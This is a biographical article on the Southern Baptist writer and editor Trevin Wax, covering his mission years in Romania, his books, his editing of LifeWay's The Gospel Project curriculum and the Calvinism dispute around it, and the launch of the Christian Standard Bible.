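# Trevin Wax: the career of a Southern Baptist editor, author and columnist

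## Education, Romania and first writings, to about 2010

Trevin Wax is an American evangelical writer and editor. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion, the authority of the Bible and the duty to spread the Christian message. Wax is vice president of resources and marketing at the North American Mission Board, an agency of the Southern Baptist Convention, and a regular columnist for The Gospel Coalition, according to The Gospel Coalition's profile *Trevin Wax*. The Alabama Baptist's *Wax challenges students to conform to Christ not culture* (2026), about his October 2026 talk at the University of Mobile, calls him vice president of research and resource development, which seems to be his older title.

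The Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, but each congregation governs itself and decides what to teach. Together the churches maintain seminaries to train pastors, mission boards, and a publisher, LifeWay Christian Resources in Nashville, where Wax worked for about eleven years. The North American Mission Board (NAMB) starts new churches and supports evangelism in North America. Biblical Recorder's *NAMB presentation to messengers highlights love for missionaries, evangelism resources* (2026) reported that its president, Kevin Ezell, presented the board's figures to the SBC's annual meeting in Orlando in June 2026. No bishop can impose a Bible course or translation on a Southern Baptist church, so the people who edit them, as Wax has for much of his career, have to persuade congregations to use them.

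The Gospel Coalition (TGC) is separate from the SBC. The theologian D. A. Carson and the pastor Tim Keller began it in 2004 as a discussion group for pastors, and it grew into a ministry known mainly for its website. It is broadly Reformed, meaning that it follows the Protestant tradition of John Calvin, which strongly emphasizes God's initiative in salvation. Its members include Baptists, Anglicans and Presbyterians, so a Southern Baptist who writes for it reaches readers well beyond his own denomination.

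### Romania, Louisville and Shelbyville

Wax moved to Romania on his own at 19 and spent five years there as a missionary and student. He earned a bachelor's degree in pastoral theology at Emanuel University of Oradea and worked in several village churches from 2000 to 2005, according to his biography on Patheos, a religion website he wrote for in 2011. Romania's communist government had fallen only in 1989, and members of the churches he served remembered it well.

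He later traced his first book to those years. In Crossway's interview *Holy Subversion*, he recalled asking, "How has my culture cluttered my view of the gospel?" While living abroad, he began to notice where American Christians thought much like their non-Christian neighbours. He also started to read about the earliest Christians, whose position under the Roman emperors reminded him of what Romanian believers had lived through.

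Wax described his return to the United States in The Gospel Coalition's *Kingdom People the Blog's Beginning* (2011). He left Romania in the middle of 2005 and within about a week had moved to Louisville, Kentucky, to study at Southern Baptist Theological Seminary. He had expected his five years of mission work to recommend him to American churches, but it did not, and at times he felt that it counted against him. He applied for posts at the seminary and in local congregations, but for more than a year he preached only as a stand-in at a couple of country churches.

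Wax finally found a post a few months after October 2006, at First Baptist Church in Shelbyville, Tennessee. He spent eighteen months in Louisville, so he probably started in early 2007. He was associate pastor, responsible for education and missions, though the bookseller WTS Books' page for *Holy Subversion* gives his title as "minister of education and missions". *Trevin Wax*, an entry in The Org's directory of company staff, lists three years there. That fits the other evidence, since Crossway still introduced him as the Shelbyville associate pastor in early 2010, when his first book had just come out, and he was an editor at LifeWay by 2011. The directory also lists a later period as teaching pastor at Third Baptist Church in Murfreesboro, Tennessee.

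After his bachelor's degree in Romania, Wax earned a Master of Divinity, the usual graduate degree for American pastors, from Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in Louisville. His PhD in theology is from the similarly named Southeastern Baptist Theological Seminary in Wake Forest, North Carolina. Both seminaries belong to the SBC. Point of View's *Trevin Wax*, a guest biography from a radio programme, lists both seminaries, and B&H Academic's *Trevin Wax*, a publisher's biography, also gives Southeastern for the doctorate. The dates are less certain. The Org, a staff directory, gives 2009 for the master's degree, which would mean that he finished it while working in Shelbyville, and 2012 to 2015 for the doctorate, but it is a weak source for either.

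Wax had been writing in public for about a decade by the time he finished his doctorate at Southeastern. The school gave its graduates signs with the words "I AM GOING TO" and a blank space. The others filled in cities, schools and employers, but Wax, almost without thinking, put "Write". Christianity Today's *For Trevin Wax, The Writerly Life Is Its Own Reward* presents this as the moment he decided to become a writer.

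### Kingdom People

Wax started his blog, *Kingdom People*, on WordPress in October 2006, just after a church position he had hoped for fell through. He was learning things in his seminary classes that he wanted to teach but had no congregation, so he used the blog as a substitute for preaching. He had posted irregularly on another site since September 2004, but now he set out to post every day, with different kinds of post for different days of the week.

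The blog became more pastoral after Wax took a church position in Shelbyville. For two years, though, he thought of it as a hobby, because he believed that real ministry happened in the local church. In late 2008, as the blog's readership grew, his own pastor and another Christian leader separately urged him to treat it as an extension of his church work and to take more care with his readers' time. Much of his later career rests on the same idea, that editing and writing for strangers can be a form of pastoral service.

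*Kingdom People* carried book reviews, interviews with theologians, and dozens of definitions of the gospel that Wax collected from Christians throughout church history. He also published four articles in *Christianity Today*, the main American evangelical magazine, in 2008 and 2009. One criticised churches for pandering to their congregations, and another reported on calls for transparency after a Southern Baptist leader's forced resignation. The other two covered a dispute over justification, the doctrine of how God counts a sinner as righteous. One was a primer on the views of two prominent pastor-theologians, and in the other, pastors described how the dispute had changed their work. These two articles put a technical dispute into terms that a church member could follow, as Wax would later do for LifeWay.

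Wax's blog moved to the website of The Gospel Coalition (TGC) in 2012. The announcement, *Welcome New Staff, Bloggers*, is undated, but it also introduces Joe Carter as a new editor, and TGC's later *TGC Welcomes Three New Editors* lists him in that post since 2012. The pastor Jared C. Wilson moved his blog to the site on the same day as Wax. TGC had already been bringing in independent blogs for some time. Kevin DeYoung, another pastor, who describes his own invitation in *A New Old Blog*, thinks he and Justin Taylor were the first two bloggers to make the move. TGC's site had drawn more than 23 million page views in the year before Wax joined, so the move gave him a far larger potential audience than a personal blog was likely to reach.

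Some of Wax's early writing may not stay online. According to The Gospel Coalition's *Update on Our Content and Editorial Standards*, its editors have begun reviewing all the formerly independent blogs to remove posts that are dated, irrelevant or out of line with the ministry's focus. They hope to finish in time for a rebuilt website in early 2027. The notice doesn't name any bloggers, but the review seems to include *Kingdom People*.

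### Holy Subversion

Crossway, an evangelical publisher, brought out *Holy Subversion: Allegiance to Christ in an Age of Rivals* in January 2010. The 160-page book has a foreword by the pastor and missions scholar Ed Stetzer. Wax had tried out some of the material in early 2007 at a conference of InterVarsity, a student ministry, where the session on naming present-day "Caesars" drew the most response.

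The argument starts from the first Christians' confession that Jesus is Lord. Wax told Crossway that a Roman emperor had nothing to fear from people who merely had private religious experiences, but did have reason to fear a community that pledged its allegiance to another king. He thinks the same was true of communist Romania, where he credits believers who lived out the gospel together with the fall of a dictator. That last claim is too strong. The Romanian revolution did begin around a church, when parishioners in Timișoara gathered to stop the eviction of their pastor, László Tőkés. But the crowds soon grew far beyond his congregation, and the regime collapsed only once the army had changed sides.

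Americans have no emperor to defy, but Wax identifies six rivals for their loyalty: self, success, money, leisure, sex and power. He puts self first because he thinks the others flow from it. He uses "subvert" to mean pushing something back down to its proper place, rather than overthrowing it. Most idols, he argues, are good things that people have ranked above God, so a Christian should demote them and then enjoy them as gifts. Because Wax doesn't want Christians to give up money and leisure altogether, the book is less hostile to ordinary American life than its title might suggest.

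In the chapter on success, which *Christianity Today* excerpted as *Holy Subversion* (2010), Wax imagines a candidate for a church job who tells the interviewers that the congregation may well shrink before it grows. Most churches would reject such a candidate, he writes, although Jesus spoke of pruning branches for the good of the tree and lost followers during his own ministry. Wax observes that American churches have more buildings and money than ever and that weekly attendance is holding steady, yet Christianity's influence on American society is fading. He asks whether the pursuit of success is undermining the churches' witness. He is right to put this as a question, because the two trends might have separate causes, but his recommendations do not depend on the answer. He wants churches to stop assuming that bigger is better, work with neighbouring congregations as partners, leave results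 to the Holy Spirit, and accept suffering as part of success. He cites the *Letter to Diognetus*, a Christian text of the late second century, on the happiness of carrying a neighbour's burdens. Growth is still welcome on this view, but it no longer measures whether a church has been faithful.

Wax was wary of the common evangelical phrase "engaging culture", which he found too vague to be useful. He saw the church as a counter-culture that criticises the society around it through its way of life and also creates a culture of its own. He based both ideas on the resurrection, arguing that if Jesus rose from the dead, God's new creation has already begun, and a congregation ought to give people a first taste of it. In *Book Review Holy Subversion by Trevin Wax*, published in The Aquila Report, a pastor singled out this vision of the church. He had expected another set of instructions for fixing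 congregations and admitted he had been ready to dislike the book. He also saw how much it had in common with Keller's *Counterfeit Gods*, another book on the idols of modern culture.

### Counterfeit Gospels

Moody Publishers proposed Wax's second book, *Counterfeit Gospels: Rediscovering the Good News in a World of False Hope*, and released it in April 2011. Wax told Stetzer in *Countering Counterfeit Gospels* that he had mixed feelings about the idea, because a book about other people's errors could easily encourage the belief that "we" alone have the true message. He decided to describe the biblical gospel attractively enough that the substitutes would lose their appeal, and to address substitutes that tempted him and his own church.

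Through his blog, Wax had noticed that readers understood the question "What is the gospel?" in different ways, and he sorts them into three camps in the first chapter of *Counterfeit Gospels* (Moody Publishers). The first camp thinks of what one would tell an unbeliever, beginning with a holy God and human guilt and ending with a call to repent. The second means only the news of Jesus's life, death and resurrection, and complains that adding anything more confuses the message with its background or with the response to it. The third means the renewal of the whole creation, and thinks that talk of individual salvation leaves most of this out.

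Wax holds that these positions are more complementary than contradictory, and he compares the way they fit together to a three-legged stool. One leg is the story the Bible tells, in four movements: creation, the fall into sin, redemption and restoration. Another is the announcement that Jesus lived in perfect obedience, died in the place of sinners, rose and now reigns. The third is the church, the community that forms when people respond to the announcement. The legs are not quite equal, since Wax says the announcement is the gospel at its core. They also don't match the three camps one for one. The hope of a renewed creation is part of the story, and the church is a separate leg, though none of the camps had put it at the centre.

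Wax's case for the story leg is the most closely argued part of the chapter. In 1 Corinthians 15 Paul sums up the gospel as Christ's death for sins, burial and resurrection. He twice adds "in accordance with the Scriptures", which ties the news to the Old Testament even in a summary that seems to favour people who want the announcement alone. The four Gospels also open by looking back to the Old Testament: Matthew with a genealogy back to Abraham, Mark with a quotation from Isaiah, Luke with songs about God's promises to Israel, and John with an echo of Genesis. Wax suggests that hearing the announcement without this background is like starting *The Lord of the Rings* with the last film. These passages are good evidence that the first Christian writers thought the news needed a context. They don't show whether that context is part of the gospel or only helps to explain it, so someone who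 wants a strict definition could accept all of Wax's examples and still limit the gospel to the announcement.

A counterfeit, in the book's other main image, is a colony of termites that eats away at one leg until the whole stool falls over. There are six, two for each leg:

| Leg of the stool | Counterfeits |
|---|---|
| Story | Therapeutic (the human problem is a lack of fulfilment); judgmentless (God will condemn nobody) |
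| Announcement | Moralistic (Christ offers a second chance to behave better); quietist (faith is a private matter) |
| Community | Activist (a social or political cause holds the church together); churchless (a believer can do without the church) |

*Six counterfeit Gospels, by Trevin Wax* (2011), a post on a Baptist blog, uses the therapeutic gospel to show how damage to one of the three legs affects the others. In that gospel, if sin is mainly something that robs people of fullness, then Christ's death serves to prove their worth and help them reach their potential, and the church is there to make them happy.

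Wax chose the six counterfeit gospels with help from readers of his blog, *Kingdom People*. He recounts in The Gospel Coalition's *6 Counterfeit Gospels in Light of Story, Announcement, and Community* that he listed nine candidates and asked people to vote for those most common among evangelicals. The result is a fair guide to what worried his readers, but it doesn't reliably show what American evangelicals believed.

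In an extract published in Christianity Today (2011), Wax applies the scheme to the sentence "Christ died for me." On a bus to a youth camp, a fellow counsellor told him that she had grown up Catholic and had always believed that Jesus died for the sins of the world, but had grasped that he died for her only at a Christian concert. Wax had grown up in evangelical churches that constantly stressed "for me", and that summer he was just discovering that Christ also died "for us", to gain a people, and finally "for God", for God's own glory. He argues that preachers need all three, because speaking only of "for me" makes the church seem optional, while speaking only of "for us" and "for God" never challenges the individual listener to trust in Christ.

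The book came out amid a wider argument about how to define the gospel. Patheos' *Trevin Wax and the Gospel* observed that some Christians defined it by God's love, others by his wrath, by justice or by joining a church. Stetzer, who had at first been uneasy about the title, praised the book warmly, but he had written the earlier foreword and was hardly a neutral judge. The blogger Tim Challies, in his review *Counterfeit Gospels*, decided that there was room for another book about the gospel. He especially liked that Wax describes each leg of the stool before its two counterfeits, because he thought a book about frauds could otherwise make them look attractive.

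## Curriculum and Bible publishing at LifeWay, about 2010 to 2021

Ed Stetzer, who had written the foreword to *Holy Subversion*, brought Wax to LifeWay. Stetzer was the general editor of a planned Bible-study curriculum, and he asked Wax, then still in Shelbyville, to help start it. Wax began as content editor in November 2010, according to Miller's interview *The Gospel Project* (2012). A year later LifeWay put the new adult lessons and two similar products for students and children under one name, The Gospel Project, and Wax became managing editor for all ages.

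Southern Baptist churches usually teach the Bible in small classes sorted by age, and most of the teachers are volunteers. Every quarter, LifeWay sells these classes new guides for leaders and booklets for members. The editor of a popular series therefore strongly influences what thousands of untrained teachers tell their classes.

LifeWay already had two main series. Explore the Bible covers the Bible book by book over eight years, and Bible Studies for Life starts from the problems of daily living. Churches had asked for something more "in-depth", but Wax told Baptist Press in April 2012 that people meant different things by the word. Some wanted more information, and others wanted advice they could apply at once. He planned to provide both, as long as the information was tied to the Bible's one large story and the advice followed from what God had already done.

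### How The Gospel Project works

A full cycle takes three years, in twelve quarters of about thirteen weeks. When the series began in September 2012, children followed the Bible's events in order, while students and adults studied Christian doctrines, loosely following the plan of a Baptist textbook, *A Theology for the Church*. The first quarter for students and adults was about how God makes himself known, and the next two surveyed the Old and New Testaments. By the autumn of 2018, LifeWay had put all ages on one chronological plan, so a parent and a child could study the same part of the Bible in the same week. Hayes (2018) recommended this plan to group leaders in *Fall 2018 Leader Tips*. Adults no longer studied doctrines in a systematic order, though their lessons still explain a doctrine when it comes up in the story.

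LifeWay's *Adults Preview Guide* (2024) sets out the current cycle, which runs from autumn 2024 to summer 2027. Six quarters cover the Old Testament, four cover the life of Jesus and the first part of Acts, and two cover the rest of Acts, the letters and Revelation. Half the time goes to the Old Testament, which makes up about three quarters of a Protestant Bible, and nearly a third goes to the four Gospels, which make up about a tenth.

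Wax had writers of student and adult lessons answer three questions. How does the topic fit into the big story of Scripture? What is distinctively Christian about how the writer treats it? How does it equip the church for its mission? The second is the most demanding, because a lesson on generosity fails it if the lesson would work equally well at a school assembly.

Wax built *Gospel-Centered Teaching* (2013), a short book for people who lead classes and small groups, on the same three questions. They closely resemble the three-legged stool of *Counterfeit Gospels*. The first question is about the Bible's story and the second is about the announcement about Jesus, but the third is about mission, whereas the stool's third leg is the church community. Teachers can apply the questions as easily to a lesson they have bought as to one they are writing, so the method does not depend on LifeWay's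 materials.

### David and Goliath

This approach is hardest to apply to Old Testament stories, since they do not name Jesus. Wax told Baptist Press that his team asked what each story revealed about God and then how it pointed forward to Jesus. *David Fought Goliath* (2023), a leader guide for older children, came out after he left LifeWay but follows the same two steps.

The teacher prepares during the week with a short study of 1 Samuel 17. It focuses on the honour of God's name, which Goliath mocks and David invokes, and ends with Paul's statement that God gave Jesus the name above every name. In class the children draw a giant, then throw marshmallows through hoops or test whether small magnets can be strong. The teacher tells the story or shows a video, perhaps with nine feet of tape on the wall to show Goliath's height.

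The next part is the "Christ Connection", a short paragraph included in every lesson. In it, the Israelites could not defeat Goliath themselves, so God gave David the power to do it, and David "reminds us of Jesus", who saves people from sin and death. The teacher then explains how to become a Christian. The class also hears about a missionary couple in Madagascar who helped make 20-minute radio Bible stories when the pandemic closed the churches.

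This lesson places the child among the frightened soldiers, who need someone else to win for them, whereas the familiar Sunday-school version casts the child as David and teaches bravery. Wax had promised that children would get more than "be good", and the lesson mostly fulfils that promise, although the discussion afterwards opens with the question of whether they can be brave like David.

Some lessons in LifeWay's *The Gospel Project for Kids* (2024) are tied to Jesus more firmly than others, depending on the passage. The creation lesson relies on Colossians 1, where Paul writes that everything was created through Christ and for him. The Goliath lesson has no such text and relies on a resemblance, so "reminds" is a suitably modest verb. The book of 1 Samuel tells the story partly to explain how David came to eclipse King Saul, though the children hear very little about that. Linking each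 week's lesson to Jesus connects the parts of the Bible, but it can crowd out a passage's original purpose.

### The dispute over Calvinism

Months before the launch, some Southern Baptists suspected that The Gospel Project would promote Calvinism, the doctrine that God alone determines who is saved. Two of Calvinism's five traditional points trouble other Baptists most: that God chose certain people for salvation before the world began, regardless of what they would do, and that Christ died only for them. Many Southern Baptists believe instead that Christ died for everyone and that each person is free to accept or refuse him.

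Gerald Harris, editor of Georgia's Baptist newspaper, made the suspicion public on 9 February 2012. In *The Calvinists Are Here*, Harris (2012) wrote that it would be surprising if the curriculum were not marked by "an unmistakable Reformed theology". He pointed out that Wax acknowledged the influence of Reformed writers such as John Piper, J. I. Packer and Tim Keller, and that the advisers and writers were mostly Reformed too. One adviser, James MacDonald, had called congregational government a tool of "the enemy of our souls", although the publisher he advised belongs to self-governing congregations.

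LifeWay replied the next day. In *Response to 'The Christian Index' Feb. 9, 2012, editorial*, King (2012) called the accusations false and complained that Harris had not asked for samples. According to Baptist Press, Stetzer wrote that Calvinism had become a Baptist bogeyman.

Wax had already answered much of this in an interview with Miller, published the day before the editorial, because bloggers had raised it earlier. He said eight of the eleven advisers were Southern Baptists and the other three were from other Baptist groups. They had commented on the structure but had no continuing role, and nobody had asked them whether they were Calvinists. The test for writers and editors was the Baptist Faith and Message, the SBC's statement of faith, which both sides can affirm.

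Harris's evidence was about the people involved, so it could not show what the lessons taught. But Wax did not really refute the point about people, and he admitted that he did not know how many of the advisers were Calvinists. He had looked for advisers known for reading the whole Bible as a book about Christ, an approach then popular among Reformed pastors, which could easily have produced a largely Reformed panel without anyone intending it.

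When Wax was asked about his own position, he answered, "I'm a Christian – Baptist – Amyraldian. In that order." Amyraldians follow Moïse Amyraut, a seventeenth-century French theologian who taught that Christ died for everyone, although only those whom God has chosen will believe. Wax also rejected the view, common among Calvinists, that God must give a person new spiritual life before that person can have faith. He was closer to Calvinism than many Southern Baptists, but he did not hold the full system that Harris feared.

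Critics who had read sample lessons made a stronger case in August. Allen's *Concerns voiced about new curriculum* (2012) reports that Emir Caner, president of a Baptist college in Georgia, objected that the authors and sources cited leaned clearly towards Calvinism and that the material played down what was distinctively Southern Baptist. Ralph Green, a pastor in Maryland, found "subtle seeds" of Calvinism as well as obvious ones and decided not to use the lessons. But a member of a class that had tried the first four lessons wrote in a letter to The Alabama Baptist, printed as *Gospel Project*, that they had found nothing about predestination and that the people quoted included Arminians, who reject the Calvinist account of it.

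*Why does the Gospel appear to have a Reformed slant* describes LifeWay's standing policy on disputed points, which is to present the positions that the Baptist Faith and Message allows and go no further. This makes the curriculum neutral only among Southern Baptists. The Baptist Faith and Message also includes the doctrine that true believers never finally fall away, which is one of the five points of Calvinism but is accepted by most Southern Baptists. Wax told a Methodist church interested in the lessons that they would follow the Baptist view on this doctrine.

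A later adult lesson fits the policy. In LifeWay's *Alive with Christ* (2019), written for Easter 2020, the leader explains that the Holy Spirit drew believers to the truth, that they repented and believed, and that everyone who calls out to God for salvation will receive eternal life. A Calvinist and a non-Calvinist could both teach this lesson. It is hard to call it indoctrination, though one lesson from eight years later is not enough to judge what Caner and Green saw in the samples.

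The wider argument eased somewhat in 2013, when a 19-member SBC advisory committee concluded that the two camps could work together, as reported in Christianity Today's *Will New Calvinism Report Calm Tensions Among Southern*. In June 2014 The Gospel Project held a breakfast discussion of the subject for more than 500 people. Wax recalled in The Gospel Coalition's *Reflections on The Gospel Project Panel on Calvinism and Mission* that he was hesitant when a colleague proposed it. On the panel he argued that extreme Calvinism was not the only threat to evangelism, since many non-Calvinists behaved as though nobody urgently needed to hear the gospel, with the same result.

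### How many people used it

The dispute did not visibly hurt sales. Nearly 6,000 churches had downloaded samples by April 2012, and in August Wax said that orders were almost twice the forecast. According to LifeWay's *Evangelical Interest Contributes to The Gospel Project Growth* (2012), LifeWay went back to the printer for a fourth time in September, when Stetzer thought it very likely that half a million people would be taking part by the spring. Wax told the Biblical Recorder in 2022 that the original goal for the first quarter had been 50,000.

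In July 2018 LifeWay reported that nearly 1.5 million adults, teenagers and children had used the series since 2012. In December 2022, *The Gospel Project celebrates 10 years, millions of users* (Wilson, 2022) quoted a LifeWay director referring to "millions of people around the world". Both figures are the publisher's own. The 2018 figure looks like a running total, so it does not show how many people used the lessons on any one Sunday.

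The series also spread beyond the SBC. In 2012, an official of the Evangelical Free Church of America recommended it to its churches. By 2022, there were editions in Chinese, Korean, Vietnamese, French and Spanish, and translators were working on one in Romanian.

### The Christian Standard Bible

On 10 August 2016 Wax became Bible and Reference Publisher at B&H Publishing Group, LifeWay's book and Bible division (B&H Publishing Group, *Trevin Wax Named B&H Bible & Reference Publisher*, 2016). Some biographies call him director for Bibles and reference, apparently the same job. Brian Dembowczyk took over as managing editor of The Gospel Project around 2015 or 2016, and Wax later held Stetzer's former title of general editor alongside his other work.

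His first large task was to launch the Christian Standard Bible (CSB), a revision of the Holman Christian Standard Bible, which had first appeared in 1999. The revision was complete when he arrived, and his predecessor, Jeremy Howard, had already begun arranging its publication. A Bible publisher decides which editions of a translation to make and for whom, has them printed and bound, and markets them. Seven months into the job, Wax wrote in *Four Surprises in Publishing* that he had to learn the mechanics of production, the theology behind translation choices and the marketing of a translation all at once.

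Bible translators have long disagreed over whether to follow the original wording closely or to put its meaning into natural English. The CSB's translators call their approach "optimal equivalence". They stay close to the original wording where the result is clear and depart from it where a literal version would mislead or confuse. The revision also restored the traditional "LORD" where the Holman version had printed God's name as "Yahweh", which it did in hundreds of places, and stopped capitalising pronouns for God. Where Paul addresses a whole congregation, as at the start of 1 Corinthians 15, the CSB changed "brothers" to "brothers and sisters".

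In the announcement by Earls (2017), *Lifeway releases new Christian Standard Bible*, Wax said that the translation "combines accuracy and readability without compromise". This is a publisher's slogan, since a translation that seeks to balance the two has to give up a little of one or the other in many verses, and translators need skill to choose where.

He made a better case for readability in *Q&A with Trevin Wax, Publisher of the Newly Revised Christian Standard Bible* (2017). LifeWay's research showed that people often owned and respected several Bibles but seldom opened them. Most blamed a lack of time, which Wax admitted no publisher could fix. Almost as many found the Bible hard to understand, and a clearer translation might help with that.

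The full text went online in January 2017, and printed copies followed in March. B&H had also agreed with two other evangelical publishers, Baker and David C. Cook, for them to publish CSB products from 2018. Howard told Publishers Weekly that Baker was strong in reference and academic books and Cook in curriculum, so each could reach new buyers. LifeWay also had a large outlet of its own in The Gospel Project, which prints its Bible passages from the CSB. Wax was general editor of the *CSB Worldview Study Bible*, according to Crossmap's *Trevin K. Wax*.

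His last post at LifeWay was senior vice president of theology and communications. An undated biography from the C.S. Lewis Institute gives him that title and lists *Rethink Your Self*, which came out in 2020, so he probably held the post around then. In 2021 he left for the North American Mission Board.

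## The doctorate and the books on culture, 2017 to 2020

Wax earned his doctorate while working at LifeWay. He took his first classes at Southeastern in 2012 and graduated in December 2015, according to Southeastern Seminary's *Equipped for the Kingdom* (2025). Each class met on campus for an intensive week, and Wax sometimes took two back to back. He chose the school for its teachers of missiology, the study of how Christians take their message into other cultures. After his years in Romania, he wanted to look at the United States as a missionary would.

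His dissertation was about "eschatological discipleship", which became the title of his academic book in 2018. By then he had published a popular book based on the same ideas, and another popular book followed in 2020. A review in Ethics and Culture describes the academic book as an open statement of the theology behind his popular writing. Most readers therefore encountered the applications before the theory. B&H, LifeWay's book division, published all three books.

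### This Is Our Time

*This Is Our Time: Everyday Myths in Light of the Gospel* came out on 1 March 2017, according to NetGalley. Its eight chapters cover smartphones, films, the pursuit of happiness, shopping, politics, marriage, sex, and the belief that society is always improving or always getting worse. Wax uses "myth" to mean a story about the good life that people absorb through their habits and seldom examine.

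Wax treats every myth in the same way. Challies explains in his review, *This Is Our Time*, that Wax begins with the longing behind the myth, because people usually believe a story when they want something in it to be true. He then looks for the lie, the false way in which the story promises to satisfy that longing. Finally, he argues that the Christian gospel both corrects the lie and meets the longing. The Toronto pastor Darryl Dash, in a DashHouse review also titled *This Is Our Time*, reports that Wax calls people who see the lie but miss the longing "lie-detector Christians" and those who see the longing but miss the lie "complimentary Christians."

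This approach is more generous than condemnation, and it gives a Christian something to agree on with a neighbour. But it cannot settle which story is true. An atheist could apply the same steps to Christianity, granting that people long for forgiveness and life after death and then calling the gospel a false way of satisfying those longings. Wax needs separate reasons for thinking the gospel is true as well as attractive.

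Wax uses this method in the chapter on smartphones, which opens Perlego's extract from *This Is Our Time*. The chapter begins with three teenage girls whom Ira Glass interviewed for the public radio programme *This American Life*. In the studio they take a picture of themselves and post it on Instagram. They expect two "likes" in the first minute and get three. Wax warns against dismissing them as vain, because they are playing a complicated social game. A comment shows how close two people are, and if a best friend leaves none, a girl may wonder what is wrong. One of the girls, Julia, says that commenting is "a social obligation" and that she feels like a brand.

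Wax thinks adults play too because they also want to be relevant. He likes some things about his own phone, such as the maps that make up for his poor sense of direction. He also approves of filters that block pornography, but they deal only with what people look at, as though the phone itself were neutral. He worries more about what happens to people who are always looking at it. The phone's settings and apps suit its owner's interests, so owners carry around a small world with themselves in the middle. Wax concludes that the phone's main myth is "you are the center of the universe".

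That describes a personalised phone better than it describes the girls. They spend their time working out where they stand with everybody else, and Julia's word "obligation" suggests that she feels judged rather than in charge. Their longing is for other people's acceptance. Wax later spoke to this in an interview with Warren Smith of WORLD Radio, when he described Jesus as a friend who accepts people as they are and then calls them to grow, which would mean that Christians already have approval before they look for it from others.

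Publishers Weekly's unsigned review, *This Is Our Time* (2017), described Wax as direct and persuasive on technology and consumerism, but said that his tone on marriage and sexuality "becomes preachy and borders on fundamentalist". The subject probably accounts for much of the difference, since many people who never go to church also worry about their phones. In the marriage chapter, Wax argues against the idea that marriage exists mainly to make the couple happy. Ethics and Culture's *A Book for Our Times* summarises his alternative, that God intended marriage to make people holy and to bring God glory, and a reader who doubts this starts with much less in common with Wax.

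Ethics and Culture admired the book but thought it would date quickly and in twenty years would be useful mainly as a model of how to write such criticism. That is a reasonable drawback to accept when writing about Instagram, and Wax's theory requires him to accept it, since he believes that Christians have to deal with the particular time they live in.

### Eschatological Discipleship

B&H Academic released *Eschatological Discipleship: Leading Christians to Understand Their Historical and Cultural Context* on Easter Sunday, 1 April 2018. Wax wrote in his announcement that the book, like *This Is Our Time*, is based on the need for Christians to ask "What time is it?", but goes much deeper into what the question means.

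Discipleship is the training of Christians to follow Jesus in belief and conduct. Eschatology is teaching about where history is going and how it ends, and many American Christians associate it with charts of the last days and guesses about the Antichrist. Wax uses it more broadly, to mean any expectations about the future that shape how people live now. Warnock (2018), in *Eschatological Discipleship*, quotes Wax's full definition of the combined phrase as spiritual formation that gives Christians wisdom about the setting they live in, in contrast to rival ideas of time and progress. This formation also calls for "contextualized obedience", which is conduct that fits the setting and shows that Christians believe the Bible's account of the past, present and future.

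Wax took the question "What time is it?" from the English New Testament scholar N. T. Wright, who thinks that every worldview has to answer it. One reason Wax asks it is that Christians claim God has acted in history and is directing it toward a goal, so he thinks they should not treat obedience as timeless. Another is that a wise choice is one that turns out well, and someone with false beliefs about the future is likely to choose badly.

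His biblical evidence comes mostly from the New Testament. In Romans 13, Paul tells his readers to give up the deeds of darkness because the night is nearly over, and in Philippians 3 he calls them citizens of heaven. These passages show that Paul based moral instructions on beliefs about the future. But Paul has in mind the whole period between Christ's resurrection and his return, which includes 1518 as much as 2018. Wax also wants Christians to understand what is peculiar to their own century. His best text for that is a line in 1 Chronicles about the men of Issachar, who "understood the times" and knew what Israel should do, but he rests a good deal on a short remark about a political moment.

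Wax then compares the Christian account of history with three rivals that he finds in Western culture.

The Enlightenment, the seventeenth- and eighteenth-century movement that trusted in reason, presented history as a climb out of religious darkness towards freedom. Warnock hears this story whenever someone accuses an opponent of being "on the wrong side of history". Another review, The Gospel Coalition's *‘What’s the Time?’ Is a Christian Question*, notes that Wax warns Christians against the opposite mistake of treating the past as a golden age. He wants them to answer the myth of progress with hope in God's promises.

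The sexual revolution, in Wax's account, extends that story to sex and identity. In this version, old rules held people back and breaking them is liberation, so society can only move in one direction. Warnock adds that a 21-year-old about to begin a gender transition told him that in ten or twenty years people would think no more of it than of being left-handed. This belief about the future is an eschatology in Wax's sense, because it was helping someone make a decision in the present. Wax advises churches to take sexual sin more seriously than the surrounding culture does, especially among their own leaders, and to take sex itself less seriously, as only one part of a person's life.

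Consumerism offers a journey from poverty to wealth and from unhappiness to satisfaction. Wax compares its promise to a carrot on a stick, which moves forward as the shopper does. Its sales mark the seasons as religious feasts once did, and it leads people to choose a church by its features. Wax recommends that Christians treat possessions as entrusted to them by God, commit themselves to a congregation, and observe the old church year again. This is his sharpest account of daily life, but consumerism is the weakest fit for his theory. The Enlightenment and the sexual revolution include a view of where society is heading, whereas consumerism mostly makes promises to the individual buyer and could continue forever without history reaching a goal.

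Two reviewers of *Eschatological Discipleship* criticized its treatment of sex from opposite sides. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer wished Wax "had had the courage" to argue that God made the differences between men and women and that these will last in the resurrection. The Australian theologian Michael Bird, who had endorsed the book, was less sure than Wax that the sexual revolution was all bad. In his Patheos review, he suggested that the #MeToo movement against sexual abuse might be one expression of that revolution's quest for equality, though he agreed with Wax that sexual desire should not be the most important fact about a person. Bird also wanted chapters on Islam, Marxism and postmodernism. The omission of Marxism is surprising, since it has a more explicit theory of history than consumerism does.

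The most searching criticism came from Tony Payne, who works in student ministry in Sydney. In his review, *Eschatological Discipleship*, Payne praised the argument but said that Wax never directly addresses how much of the promised new creation Christians should expect to see in the present. He suspected that Wax held a fairly optimistic view, like Wright's and Keller's, because Wax approvingly quotes a line of Bird's about the seeds of the new creation already budding. The answer affects almost everything Wax recommends, because a Christian who expects the world to be partly renewed before Christ returns has more reason to work at reforming its culture than one who expects renewal only afterwards.

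### Expressive individualism

In the chapter on the sexual revolution, Wax remarks that being true to oneself can become exhausting. People feel exhilarated when they throw off society's restraints, but later they begin to wonder whether the true self is good enough. Wax (2018) soon returned to the idea in *Expressive Individualism*, a column dated 16 October that began a series on the effects of expressive individualism. The Gospel Coalition lists nine columns from that autumn. Wax told Smith that pastors were printing them to discuss at staff meetings, and that he first thought of writing *Rethink Your Self* after finishing the series.

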